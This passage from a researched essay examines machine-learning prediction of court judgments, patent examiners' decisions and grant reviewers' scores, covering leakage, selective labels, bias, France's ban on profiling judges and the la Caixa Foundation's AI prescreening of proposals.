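The researchers also asked whether the models relied on the same paragraphs a lawyer would. Their specialist marked the paragraphs that suggested a violation. If she had marked eight in a case, the researchers took the eight that most influenced the model and counted how many of them she had also marked.

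| Model | Prediction score | Overlap with the specialist's paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs picked at random | – | 28% |
| Original model | 81.2 | 30% |
| Trained without paragraph numbers | 82.7 | 32% |
| Adversarial training added | 81.5 | 34% |

The original model's overlap was no better than chance, given the margin of error. Removing the misleading cues improved the overlap a little but barely changed the prediction score, so the problem had not shown up in the score. The overlap stayed below 50% in all of the team's tests. It isn't clear how high it should be, because only one specialist marked these cases and another lawyer might have marked them differently.

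Deciding what counts as misleading also takes judgment. Santosh and colleagues treat the country as irrelevant, since judges should not rule against a government because of which country it represents. But they also mention problems specific to certain states, such as prison overcrowding, and a complaint about overcrowding may be more credible when the country has a record of it.

Watson and colleagues tested a different remedy on 33,158 UK Employment Tribunal claims, also using text derived from published decisions. A language model picked out 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". A classifier that saw only those phrases scored 56, compared with 62 for the full version and about 51 for legal experts given the same case summaries. But a classifier retrained without the phrases still scored almost 62. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers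 can use published judgments if they check them for leakage first.

That conclusion may be too optimistic. Blanking out 200 phrases doesn't remove the effect of a judge's choice of which facts to include. The list of phrases is also doubtful, since the language model agreed with a law professor on only 53% of a sample of 30. One phrase on it, "unauthorised deduction from", looks more like the name of a type of wage claim than a sign of who won. A classifier that uses it may have learned that such claims often succeed, which a claimant could have known in advance.

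Most research in the field has the same weakness. In 2023, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded that only about 7% of them actually predicted any. Most of the others classified cases using text that the outcome had already shaped.

### Language models

Large language models have not yet solved these problems. In the tribunal study, the language model DeepSeek scored 47 without examples and 54 with five examples, below a simple classifier that counts phrases. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and relevant national law from 22 recent Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression. It predicted the outcome correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the instructions. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%, one case fewer than the best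 result.

Raina and colleagues were more interested in the model's reasoning. Three senior law students compared it with the court's own and rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly it covered each step of the legal test. Giving the model detailed instructions from a legal expert raised the ratings but not the accuracy of its predictions. The average rating was 4.27 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong, so a thorough analysis did not indicate a correct prediction.

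One case concerned a Turkish prisoner who had been denied printed material sent from outside. The court accepted the restriction because guards could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 overlooked this practical difficulty and gave weight to a Turkish court's ruling that a higher court had since overturned.

The study tested only one model on 22 cases, and that model already had a successor by the end of the project, so its results don't rule out that language models predict these judgments well. Testing language models is harder than testing earlier systems because a model may have been trained on the judgment or commentary on it. Up to about half the cases came out before GPT-5.4's training data ended. Other researchers have moved on to a harder task. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting how much compensation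 the court awards for non-financial harm.

### Whether law has merit apart from the decision

A drug is safe or unsafe regardless of what the regulator decides, but it is less clear that a legal claim can be good or bad independently of the highest court's ruling. If it can't, a model that perfectly predicted the court's rulings would also perfectly predict the merit of the claims.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes came close to that view in *The Path of the Law* (1897), where he told law students that by the law he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He gave the example of a bad man who cares nothing for morality but wants to avoid prison and damages, and so needs a lawyer to tell him what the courts are likely to do. If Holmes's phrase is taken as a definition, a bias shared by nearly every judge, such as distrust of a certain kind of applicant, is part of the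 law and can't be distinguished from the merits of a case.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that defining law as a prediction of what courts will do makes no sense from the judge's side. A judge who wonders what the law requires is looking for a reason to rule one way or the other, and a forecast of their own ruling would not supply one. Judges treat legal rules as standards they ought to follow, and Hart argued that this is also why outsiders can predict their rulings.

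Hart compared courts to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. If the score were simply whatever the scorer said, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Similarly, a supreme court's decision can be final and still be mistaken. Hart accepted that in some cases the rules are unclear and judges have to choose. In those cases there may be no correct answer for a model to find, though Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought there almost always was one.

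Holmes's view is partly defensible because he was describing the law as a practising lawyer needs to see it. A client deciding whether to spend years on a Strasbourg complaint wants a forecast that includes the judges' prejudices, and past decisions are the right training target for that purpose. Hart's objection applies when the forecast reaches the judges, because a judge who defers to it is asking what colleagues usually do instead of what the convention requires.

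The court's procedure fits Hart's account better than Holmes's. After a panel of seven judges has ruled, a party can ask for the case to go to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which sometimes reaches the opposite result. Lawyers then argue about whether the panel got the law wrong, which would make little sense if its ruling had settled what the law was. A follower of Holmes could answer that the lawyers are only trying to influence the next decision. Either way, the Grand Chamber hears too few cases to provide much training data, and its judges may share the panel's biases.

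Pasquale and Cashwell effectively side with Hart, though they are criticising the 2016 study. They call its approach a "jurisprudence of behaviorism" because it treats a judge as a device that turns inputs into outputs and ignores the meaning of the words in between. One of the topics that best predicted rulings on private and family life included the words "son", "body", "result" and "russian". A court that used such a model to decide which applications to hear first might favour sons over daughters, or Russians over Poles, for no legal reason.

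They also suggest that with enough variables, something as irrelevant as the size of judges' buttons might have predicted the outcomes equally well. This is their weakest argument, because Aletras and colleagues tested the model on cases it had not seen, where a pure coincidence would usually fail to predict the outcomes. The cues that Santosh and colleagues found were stable features of how the court writes rather than coincidences, so they carried over to new cases.

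The concern about sorting applications is stronger, because Aletras and colleagues had proposed giving priority to likely violations. By their count, the court delivered 891 judgments on the merits in 2015, while single judges, whose decisions are not published, rejected or struck out some 78,700 applications. A sorting tool would therefore have to handle a large number of applications quite unlike the cases it was trained on.

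Pasquale and Cashwell also see a danger in lawyers using predictions. If judges are biased against a certain kind of claim, an accurate model will predict that such claims will lose. This will discourage lawyers from bringing them, and judges will have fewer chances to change their minds. If such tools spread anyway, Pasquale and Cashwell want all parties to have access to them and lawyers to tell the judge and the other side when they use them.

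### France's ban on profiling judges

In March 2019 France made it a crime to profile judges by name. Article 33 of a justice reform law opened court decisions to the public as data but prohibited reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. The law does not forbid predicting the outcome of a case from its facts, but an experiment on French courts like the one that used judges' surnames in Strasbourg would probably break it.

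France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban the same month. It accepted the legislature's concern that profiles could expose judges to pressure and encourage litigants to seek out favourable courts. Supporters of the ban can also argue that the profiles would often be wrong. French panels deliberate in secret and do not publish dissents, so a judge's name on a ruling does not show how they voted. Judges who specialise in difficult cases could also look harsh for the same reason that Garlicki's panels looked reluctant to find violations.

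Opponents of the ban reply that judges exercise public power and that the public should be able to check whether they use it evenly. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty published figures suggesting that some French administrative judges rejected foreigners' appeals against deportation far more often than others. Differences in their cases may have explained part of that, but the law now forbids the sort of analysis needed to find out. Even with the ban, large law firms know the reputations of the judges they appear before, while someone bringing a single case does not.

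Replacing judges' names with codes meets some of these objections. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) did this to comply with French privacy law. It used 18,937 decisions on where children should live to study whether individual appeal judges influence child custody rulings. Codes are enough to measure how much judges differ, which is all the New York bail study needed, but they would not help a parent show that a particular judge nearly always rules against fathers.

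## Predicting what patent examiners will allow

The United States does not ban the profiling of patent examiners as France does for judges, and companies openly sell forecasts based on a named examiner's record. Researchers have also trained models to predict examiners' decisions from the text of applications. One economist has compared a model of examiners' decisions with a model of how often later patents cite an invention.

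### How examination works

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after filing. Its claims, a list of numbered sentences, define what it covers. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office checks that the invention is the kind of thing the law allows patents on (eligibility), that it is new (novelty), and that it would not have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. The application must also describe the invention clearly.

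An invention lacks novelty only if a single earlier document discloses every part of it. To show that an invention is obvious, the examiner may combine several documents and argue that a skilled person would have put them together, which leaves more room for judgment. Examiners spend only about 19 hours on an application. Rai (2019), in *Machine Learning at the Patent Office*, cites a 2015 government survey in which 67% of examiners said they had too little time to search for earlier documents.

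Avivi (2024), in *Are Patent Examiners Gender Neutral?*, studied more than 1.2 million patent applications by US inventors, filed between late 2000 and the end of 2013. Examiners allowed 8.3% of them in the first round, but 64.6% eventually became patents. After a rejection, the applicant generally has three months to dispute the examiner's reasons or amend the claims, usually by narrowing them. Even after a "final" rejection, the applicant can pay for another round.

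Unsuccessful applications usually end when the applicant abandons them. A model trained on final outcomes therefore learns partly from examiners' decisions and partly from how much money and patience applicants had.

### How much depends on the examiner

The patent office divides its examiners into art units, teams that each specialize in one technology. *How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?* (Zheng, 2025) split the examiners in each art unit into a lenient half and a strict half. The lenient half granted about 77.6% of applications and the strict half 49.5%.

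Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026), in *The Patent Lottery*, summarize the best-known earlier research. In 2012 Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat reported that more experienced examiners grant more patents and cite less earlier work. In 2017 Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found that examiners grant more patents after a promotion, which gives them less time for each application, and that the additional patents are below average in quality.

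The examiner also affects what a successful applicant gets. Schuster (2023), in *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes*, found that patents from lenient examiners tend to be broader and more valuable to their owners, and that they raise the owner's share price more when granted. He also found that, for inventions with applications in both the United States and Europe, strict US examiners agreed with the European Patent Office more often, both when it granted a patent and when it refused one. This suggests that strict examiners are more accurate, if the European decisions were correct.

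Researchers disagree about whether these comparisons are fair. Several studies argue that, at least in some art units, supervisors hand out applications roughly in the order they arrive, so lenient and strict examiners in the same unit see similar inventions. But in 2019 Cesare Righi and Timothy Simcoe showed that examiners within a unit specialize in particular technologies, and that the more specialized ones grant less often. Some examiners may therefore look strict because they handle a difficult subject, much as judges at the European Court of Human Rights can look harsh because of the countries whose cases they hear.

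Avivi addressed this objection by comparing applications with similar text. After she accounted for the text, neither the inventors' gender nor other recorded details were systematically related to the type of examiner assigned, so assignment looked as good as random. Examiners still differed greatly, with a standard deviation in first-round leniency equal to 110% of the average allowance rate. She could check only details that the office records, but unrecorded differences between applications would have to be very large to explain that spread. Frakes and Wasserman's result is also less open to the objection because they compared the same examiners before and after promotion.

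Nobody can observe what a second examiner would have done with the same application, so Jang and colleagues simulated it. They had a language model, Qwen3, play 14 examiners with different settings for traits such as strictness and seniority, and gave each the same 100 cases that applicants had appealed. An examiner with every trait set to neutral granted the patent or asked for amendments in 41.6% of cases. Raising strictness alone cut that rate to 8.0%, while changing any other single trait moved it by no more than 7 percentage points.

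Those numbers are weaker evidence about real examiners than they seem. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they instructed the strict examiners to reject when in doubt, so only the size of the effect was unknown. They also report that the real outcome appeared among the 14 simulated decisions in 99 of 100 cases, but nearly any outcome would have appeared, because the most lenient type almost never rejected an application and the strictest types almost always did. The result for seniority is more interesting because simulated senior examiners granted more often without being instructed to, though the model's training data may have included the research that found the same thing.

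### A forecast from the examiner's record

Prosecution Insights' *Machine Learning Model Watermarking Through Fairness Bias* (2026) is a commercial forecast for a patent application of that name, filed by the software company SAP. It gives the application an 81% "grant probability" and labels the outlook "favorable". The forecast appears beside the examiner's record of 203 patents granted in 252 resolved cases.

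Dividing 203 by 252 gives 80.6%, which rounds to 81%. That is the whole calculation, according to the small print: "Grant probability derived from career allow rate." Every application before this examiner would get the same number, regardless of the invention. The examiner had rejected all 20 of SAP's claims as obvious in January 2026, but the forecast in April was still the career average.

Another 37 of the examiner's cases were pending. The career rate would be 70% if all of them failed and 83% if all succeeded.

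The other figures are harder to defend. The forecast rises to 99% if the applicant has an interview with the examiner, and the stated "interview lift" is 67%. Adding 67 points to 81 would give 148%, so the 99% must be either a cap or the examiner's grant rate in cases that had an interview. If it is the grant rate, and the lift is in percentage points, the examiner granted only 32% of applications without an interview. But applicants who have lost interest rarely ask for an interview, and those close to agreement with the examiner often do, so SAP shouldn't expect an interview to raise its chances by nearly that much.

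Prosecution Insights also compares the examiner with an estimated average for the technology center, the larger division containing the art unit, with separate figures for eligibility, novelty, obviousness and the quality of the description. Subtracting the stated differences from the examiner's figures gives a center average of exactly 40.0% on each. Real averages for four different legal tests would be very unlikely to match to a decimal place, so the 40% looks like a placeholder.

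The same subtraction gives an overall grant rate of 55.0% for the center, which is also suspiciously round. If that figure is roughly right, SAP's forecast would have been 26 points lower for the same application with an average examiner.

An examiner's record is still useful to someone deciding whether to pay for another round. By Zheng's figures, a program given only whether the examiner was in the lenient or the strict half of the art unit, and guessing accordingly, would be right about 65% of the time on a balanced test set. That figure is slightly too high, since he probably sorted the examiners using some of the same decisions, but it is still hard to match for a model that reads the application without knowing who will examine it.

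### Predicting acceptance from the text

*The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues, 2022) contains 4.5 million patent applications filed between 2004 and 2018, in the versions inventors originally submitted. Using these versions avoids one kind of leakage, since the text of a granted patent often includes changes that the examiner demanded. Applications count as rejected if the examiner rejected them and the applicant then abandoned them.

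Suzgun and colleagues trained separate models for the most common technologies, using either the abstract or the claims, and tested them on sets balanced between accepted and rejected applications. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that considers which words appear but ignores their order, had the highest accuracy, 63.96% on the claims of computing patents. BERT, a neural language model that takes context into account, scored 62.97% on the same claims. They suspect that BERT also learned little beyond individual words.

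Models trained on one technology mostly did poorly on others. Their accuracy also tended to fall on applications from other years, and it fell more quickly in fast-moving fields such as semiconductors than in medical diagnosis.

These scores are low because novelty and obviousness depend on how an invention compares with earlier ones, and the models were given only the application. A claim to a folding bicycle reads the same whether or not someone patented the design ten years ago. A model given only the claim can still learn that claims on certain subjects are rejected more often or that very broad claims tend to fail. These patterns are useful for prediction, but they don't test whether the invention is new.

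*Beyond Scaling* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. The researchers predicted whether individual claims would be allowed and measured performance by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. Using text alone, BERT scored 0.53 and a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA scored about 0.52. Adding features such as the technology class, the number of citations and a measure of similarity to the five most relevant earlier inventions raised BERT to 0.61 and LLaMA to 0.60, so information from outside the claim helped far more than a larger model did. The researchers' own method, which also maps how an application's claims depend on each other, reached 0.66.

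More recent language models may also draw on earlier patents, because their training data can include them. *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, a 2025 study, reports that GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3 model it tested beat people at predicting novelty from the claim alone. This is a modest achievement, because nobody can judge novelty properly without a search. The study doesn't settle whether the models recognized earlier inventions or picked up on the style of the claims.

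In *PatRe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models the harder task of writing the examiner's official reply. The models had to choose among four types of reply, including allowance and two kinds of rejection. The best model chose correctly 52.8% of the time, compared with about 45% for always choosing allowance. Giving the models the documents the real examiner had considered did not reliably help. Several models rejected claims the examiner had allowed by inventing conflicts with earlier work. The models were much better at writing the applicant's response to a rejection, as graded by another language model.

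The models were small or already dated, with GPT-5-mini among the strongest, so today's best systems may do considerably better. All 480 applications eventually became patents, so the test measures whether a model can tell which stage an application has reached and doesn't measure how well it predicts which applications will never become patents.

### Gender and writing style

Some features that predict a grant reflect the writer more than the invention. In *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026) found that applications with more promotional words were less likely to succeed, even after accounting for their content and the inventors' previous patents. Examiners may dislike such language, or people with weak inventions may use more of it.

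*Gendered Words and Grant Rates* (Gerhardt, Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues) examined about 256,000 applications that each named a single US inventor. The patent office had granted 64% of the men's applications and 52% of the women's. The study's models identified the inventor's gender from abstracts in transportation and mechanical engineering 57% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing names from applications might therefore not fully hide an inventor's gender.

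Gerhardt and colleagues' attempt to predict grants is less convincing. The working draft gives an accuracy of 60% in one place and 62% in another, and treats 50% as the score for guessing. But the researchers balanced their sample by gender, not by outcome. About 40% of the applications had failed, so always guessing "granted" would have scored about 60%. They conclude that writing style, such as the variety of vocabulary, mattered more to the prediction than gender or subject, but this ranking deserves little weight because the model barely predicts anything.

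Avivi's study is better designed to find bias among examiners. In the first round, examiners allowed applications from teams that included a woman almost two percentage points less often than other applications. The average gap disappeared when she compared applications with similar text, but the gap still varied from examiner to examiner, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Senior examiners were more likely to disadvantage teams with women, while younger examiners were more likely to favor them.

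This is an individual habit, so a model trained on many examiners' decisions would largely average it out. But as Avivi points out, her method would miss a tendency to undervalue subjects that more women work on, because it compares inventions only with similar ones. Gerhardt and colleagues found unusually high rejection rates in 85% of the subject groups where women were the majority, compared with 45% of those dominated by men. Those subjects may be more crowded, but if examiners do undervalue them, a model would learn to do the same from the text of the applications.

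### A model trained on later citations

Zheng tried to avoid relying on examiners' opinions by training a quality model to predict how many later patents will cite an invention in the four years after its grant. The model's inputs include a numerical summary of the claims, their similarity to earlier patents, the technology and the applicant's own citations of earlier work. A second model uses the same inputs to predict the examiner's decision.

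He trained both models on applications from 2001 to 2005 and tested them on applications from 2010 to 2013. The gap ensured that the models used only information available when the later examiners made their decisions.

Rejected applications never become patents that others can cite, so the quality model could learn only from granted ones. Zheng dealt with these selective labels by adapting the method of the New York bail study. In his illustration, the lenient examiners in an art unit grant 700 patents and the strict ones grant 500. The model removes the 200 least promising patents from the lenient group, and Zheng can then compare actual citation counts for the remaining 500 and the strict examiners' 500.

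| Who chose the patents | Average citations in four years | Average among patents with at least one citation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict examiners | 1.79 | 3.53 |
| Lenient examiners and the decision model | 2.24 | 4.15 |
| Lenient examiners and the quality model | 2.55 | 4.47 |

The quality model improved on the strict examiners by 42%, or by about 26% if patents that nobody cited are left out. The decision model improved on them by 25%, or 17% without the uncited patents. The quality model therefore did better than the decision model, as in the bail study. Strict examiners had rejected additional applications at every level of predicted quality, while the quality model rejected those with the lowest predicted quality first.

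The method suits patents less well than bail because an examiner changes the patent by making the applicant narrow the claims, whereas a judge's decision to release a defendant doesn't change the defendant's past record. Schuster found that lenient examiners grant broader patents, which may attract more citations. Some of the advantage over strict examiners could therefore come from broader claims rather than better selection. The comparison between the two models avoids this problem because both chose from the lenient examiners' patents, and the quality model was still ahead by 14%.

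The decision model's reported error implies that it explains about 62% of the variance in examiners' decisions. That is far more than one would expect, given that the text models struggled and so much depends on the examiner. The extra inputs may explain the result, but so could leakage, for example if the data listed citations more completely for granted patents than for rejected applications. Leakage would affect the quality model less, because Zheng trained and compared it using granted patents only.

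Citations are a questionable measure of merit too. An examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, but later inventors may heavily cite an application that should have failed both tests. A sound invention in a less active field may get no citations in four years. Models that predict citations to research papers have a similar weakness. Zheng recognizes that citations reflect only part of what examiners value, so he trained the decision model as well.

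He also has some evidence that doesn't rely on citations. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, and they were less likely to pay them for patents that the models would have rejected, apparently because they thought these patents were worth less. Fee payments still measure commercial value, though, and a patent that should never have been granted can be very valuable to its owner.

Zheng also estimates that using the models would raise public companies' annual return on assets by 0.35 to 0.48 percentage points. This estimate is much more speculative, because it extends a relationship observed among today's examiners to a system in which no examiner grants a patent the model would refuse, and because it assumes that applicants would keep writing their applications as they do now.

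### How applicants respond

Applicants already write with the examiner in mind. The text of an application helps determine its technology class, which determines the art unit that receives it. An attorney can describe the same software as a way of managing deliveries or as a way of routing data between devices, and the second description may send the application to a more lenient unit. Choosing the description carefully became more useful after 2014, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* made many business-software patents harder to get. Some companies now sell programs that predict which art unit a draft will go to and help attorneys steer it to a different one.

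Redrafting the application to describe how the devices exchange data may lead the attorney to claim a narrower and more technical invention, as the law requires. But if only the vocabulary changes, the application's chances improve without any gain in merit. A text model trained on past decisions would also predict better chances for the reworded application, at least until enough attorneys had made the same change.

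Zheng's quality model would be even easier to exploit. Citations of earlier work account for 28.6% of its predictive power, and he counts only those the applicant supplies. If the office used the model, attorneys could add citations with almost no effort.

Applicants can also make an invention look newer by making earlier versions harder to find. Patent law lets them define their own terms, so an application can give a familiar part an unfamiliar name. In an experiment published in 2020, Prithwiraj Choudhury, Evan Starr and Rajshree Agarwal tested whether machine learning solves this problem. They had graduate students search for earlier inventions that would defeat a patent application, some with a machine-learning search tool and others with traditional keyword search. They also gave some of the students expert advice.

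The machine-learning tool tended to return documents worded like the claims, which were not always the most relevant. Finding the relevant documents took knowledge of the field, so the researchers concluded that the tool complements expertise and doesn't replace it. The size of the effect today is uncertain because the students were not professional examiners and search tools have improved a great deal since then, but applicants still have an incentive to choose unusual words.

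In 2018 the patent office told potential suppliers of AI search tools that "Black box solutions will not be accepted". Rai thought this went too far. She argued that an examiner can explain a rejection using only the documents a tool finds, and that publishing exactly how the tool works would help applicants word their applications to evade it.

The office has since adopted several such tools. They help examiners classify applications and search for documents similar to an application or an earlier patent. In October 2025 the office began a pilot in which an AI tool searches for earlier inventions before an examiner starts work, and sends the applicant a list of up to ten documents. None of these tools estimates the chance that an examiner will allow an application. They can still affect the decision, because an examiner who never sees the closest earlier invention has little reason to reject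 the claims.

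## Screening grant proposals at the “la Caixa” Foundation

The “la Caixa” Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, uses models trained on its reviewers' past scores to decide which grant proposals the reviewers will see, whereas the patent office's AI tools help examiners search. Before relying on the models, the foundation ran them alongside its normal process for a year and found some of the mistakes they would have caused.

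### How the screening works

The foundation's main biomedical program offers three-year grants of up to €1 million to researchers in Spain and Portugal. It receives 500 to 700 proposals a year and funds roughly one in twenty. About 200 outside experts score the proposals from 1 to 8, and around 80 proposals go on to interviews. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the step the foundation added before the experts' scoring.

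That step uses three small biomedical language models, BioELECTRA and two differently trained versions of BioLinkBERT. The foundation trained all three on the full text of earlier proposals and the scores reviewers gave them, leaving out applicants' personal details and institutions. Each model sorts proposals into three classes. In 2023, the bottom class covered average scores below 5.54 and the top class covered those above 6.19.

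The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on selection committees then briefly read it, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to full review. This human check also has a legal purpose, since European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

The cutoffs between the classes are close together. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), a full review involves three experts. If one of them scores a proposal two points higher than a colleague would have, the average rises by 0.67, enough to lift the proposal from just below the lower cutoff to above the upper one.

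Requiring all three models to agree protects applicants from errors specific to one model, but does little against bias in the scores, because all three learned from the same scores. In 2022 the models put an average of about 30% of proposals in the bottom class. If their classifications had been independent, all three would have agreed on about 15 of these proposals, but they agreed on 116.

The foundation also converts the models' output into a "quality score" for each section of a proposal, to help the human checkers and eventually applicants. The score is one minus the probability that the proposal belongs in the bottom class, so it forecasts reviewers' marks. In one published example, leaving out the section on ethical and social issues raised the score. The increase reflects how the model scores proposals and doesn't show that the project would be better without the section.

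### The 2022 trial

In 2022, all 546 eligible proposals went through normal review while the models ran in the background. The models flagged 116 of them. The checkers would have restored 30 of those, so 86 would have been removed.

The models predicted the reviewers' decisions well. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues mention only one flagged proposal that reached the interviews, whereas a random selection of 116 proposals would have included about 17.

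That proposal later won funding, although two checkers had agreed to discard it. The checkers also looked at 100 proposals that only one or two models had put in the bottom class and 13 that no model had. They would have discarded one of those 13, which also won funding. Both projects were very different from what usually succeeds in the program. The experts who scored the flagged proposal had mixed opinions of it, because some thought its impact would be too local.

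In normal operation the checkers would not have seen the unflagged project, so the system would have lost only one winner. At a success rate of 5%, removing 86 proposals at random would have lost about four winners. The screening therefore seems better than chance, but one lost project is too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

The trial is less reassuring about the checkers. None of the 30 proposals they restored reached the interviews. In 2023 they restored 35 more, of which one reached the interviews. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say these cases show how important the checkers are, but none of the restored proposals won funding in either round, and the checkers failed to restore the one winning proposal that needed it.

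### Screening since 2023

The foundation began removing proposals in 2023. In 2025, it sent the remaining 638 proposals to reviewers and funded 34, according to Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Restored by checkers | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 (hypothetically) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
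| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

According to the Nature article, the foundation trained the system on successful applications. The foundation says it used scored proposals of all kinds, which is more plausible because a model cannot learn to recognize the weakest proposals from successful ones alone.

The screening saves a modest amount of reviewing. With three experts per proposal, removing 76 proposals in 2025 avoided 228 full reviews, but the checkers had to do 244 quick reviews. The foundation argues that any reduction helps because good reviewers are hard to find and complain about being sent immature proposals. The pressure on funders is also growing. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025.

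The foundation can no longer detect wrongful removals, its most serious mistakes, because a removed proposal never gets a score. This selective labels problem makes the 2022 trial more informative about such mistakes than any round since. The foundation's 2026 research and innovation calls ended in October with €32.4 million for 80 projects, according to CaixaResearch's *80 proyectos para transformar el futuro de la salud* (2026), but those figures don't show whether the screening wrongly removed any proposals.

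### What the evaluators worried about

After the trial, the foundation showed the checkers the full results at a workshop. Their first concern was unconventional proposals. The foundation agreed that the models may flag a proposal only because it differs from earlier successful ones, and said it was the checkers' job to recognize the value of such proposals. The checkers asked for guidelines that stress this. Guidelines alone would probably not be enough, since the checkers had recently missed two unusual projects.

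They also worried that the models would inherit the biases of a small group of reviewers who return each year. The foundation replied that it could enlarge the group or change its members more often. This would reduce the influence of individual reviewers' habits, but not of a bias that most biomedical researchers share. The foundation accepts that the models would inherit unconscious biases from past reviews.

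Their third concern was pressure to agree with the algorithm. Someone who knows that the algorithm has flagged a proposal may read it less charitably, so the checkers discussed whether they should be told. The foundation said hiding the flag would force them to review every proposal fully. It preferred to remind them that wrongly restoring a proposal wastes a few hours of reviewing, while wrongly removing one could lose a valuable project.

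That instruction is sensible, but the checkers in the trial still discarded a good proposal that no model had flagged. They may have assumed that almost everything on their list was weak, or they may have misjudged the proposal in a quick reading. Including a larger share of unflagged proposals would help show which explanation is right, and would also make it riskier for checkers to assume that everything on the list deserves rejection.

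Some evaluators doubted that the system was worth the effort and suggested a lottery among proposals that pass the first screening. The foundation answered that about 30% of the proposals reaching full review are still immature, and that it needs the interviews to choose among the best. As evidence, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that in 2020 the average finalist in a group of 12 moved 3.79 places between the experts' ranking and the interview panel's.

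Shuffling 12 finalists at random would move them 3.97 places on average, so the experts' scores barely predicted how the panel would rank the finalists. The panel may learn things from interviews that it can't learn from a written proposal, but the scores would predict its ranking just as poorly if that ranking were mostly noise, in which case a lottery would do about as well.

When the foundation described the system in 2024, applicants could not appeal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call this their major concern, because the checkers read quickly and have a reason to agree with the models. In 2025 the foundation planned to explain the predictions better and give the public access to the algorithm (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025, *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*). Applicants could then test the system themselves, but they could also reword a weak proposal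 until it was no longer flagged.

### The bias check and the next training set

Before the trial, the foundation checked its past evaluations for systematic bias, for example by gender and geography, and found none. Such a check can detect lower scores only for groups that the foundation records, so it would miss reviewers' dislike of unconventional methods, which the database has no field for.

Equal success rates don't rule out bias either. If the women who apply are stronger on average than the men, equal rates could hide a penalty against women. Researchers need a separate measure of merit to detect it. According to Sandström and Thelwall, Wennerås and Wold used publication records as that measure in their 1997 study of fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council. Wennerås and Wold found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same score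 from reviewers.

The foundation's check also tested the reviewers rather than the models, and a model can develop a bias of its own, as the admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues showed. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest comparing the share of women among flagged proposals with their share among all applicants, which would at least test the models directly.

The foundation retrains the models every year and plans to include removed proposals as examples of the bottom class, although they have no scores. Human checkers would help to curate these examples. But if the system had been in use in 2022, the flagged project that won funding would have entered the training data as an example of a weak proposal. Repeating this every year could make the models increasingly likely to flag unusual work. If the removed proposals were left out, the models would have fewer and fewer examples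 of the proposals they are supposed to detect.

### How well grant review measures merit

Most of these problems would matter less if reviewers' scores followed merit closely. In the best-known study of reviewer agreement, from 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two scores for the same application were, on average, no more alike than two scores for different applications. However, all 25 had eventually won funding, and reviewers would presumably agree more about a pool that included poor applications.

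Larger studies do find some agreement. Researchers often measure it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, cite values for a single reviewer of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging several reviewers improves reliability according to the Spearman–Brown formula, where *r* is the value for one reviewer and *k* the number of reviewers:

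reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With three reviewers and an *r* of 0.26, the reliability is 0.51. If “la Caixa” reviewers agree about as well as the Austrian ones, nearly half the variation in the scores used for training comes from individual reviewers' habits and noise. A model can average out much of that, but the rest of the variation still reflects both merit and biases the reviewers share. Reaching 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability, would take 6 to 15 reviewers per application at the values of *r* that Hesselberg and colleagues cite.

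Their own study covers 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. They measured how far each score was from the average for its application, and found that stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in that distance. Reviewers therefore seem to differ little in how far their scores usually are from the average. But the figure reflects only differences between reviewers, so it would miss habits that are equally strong in all of them.

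European Union reviewers look much more consistent. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) studied 24,897 proposals and found that reviewers typically differed from their group's average by 5.4 points out of 100. But if most proposals score between 75 and 95, a few points can separate a funded proposal from a rejected one.

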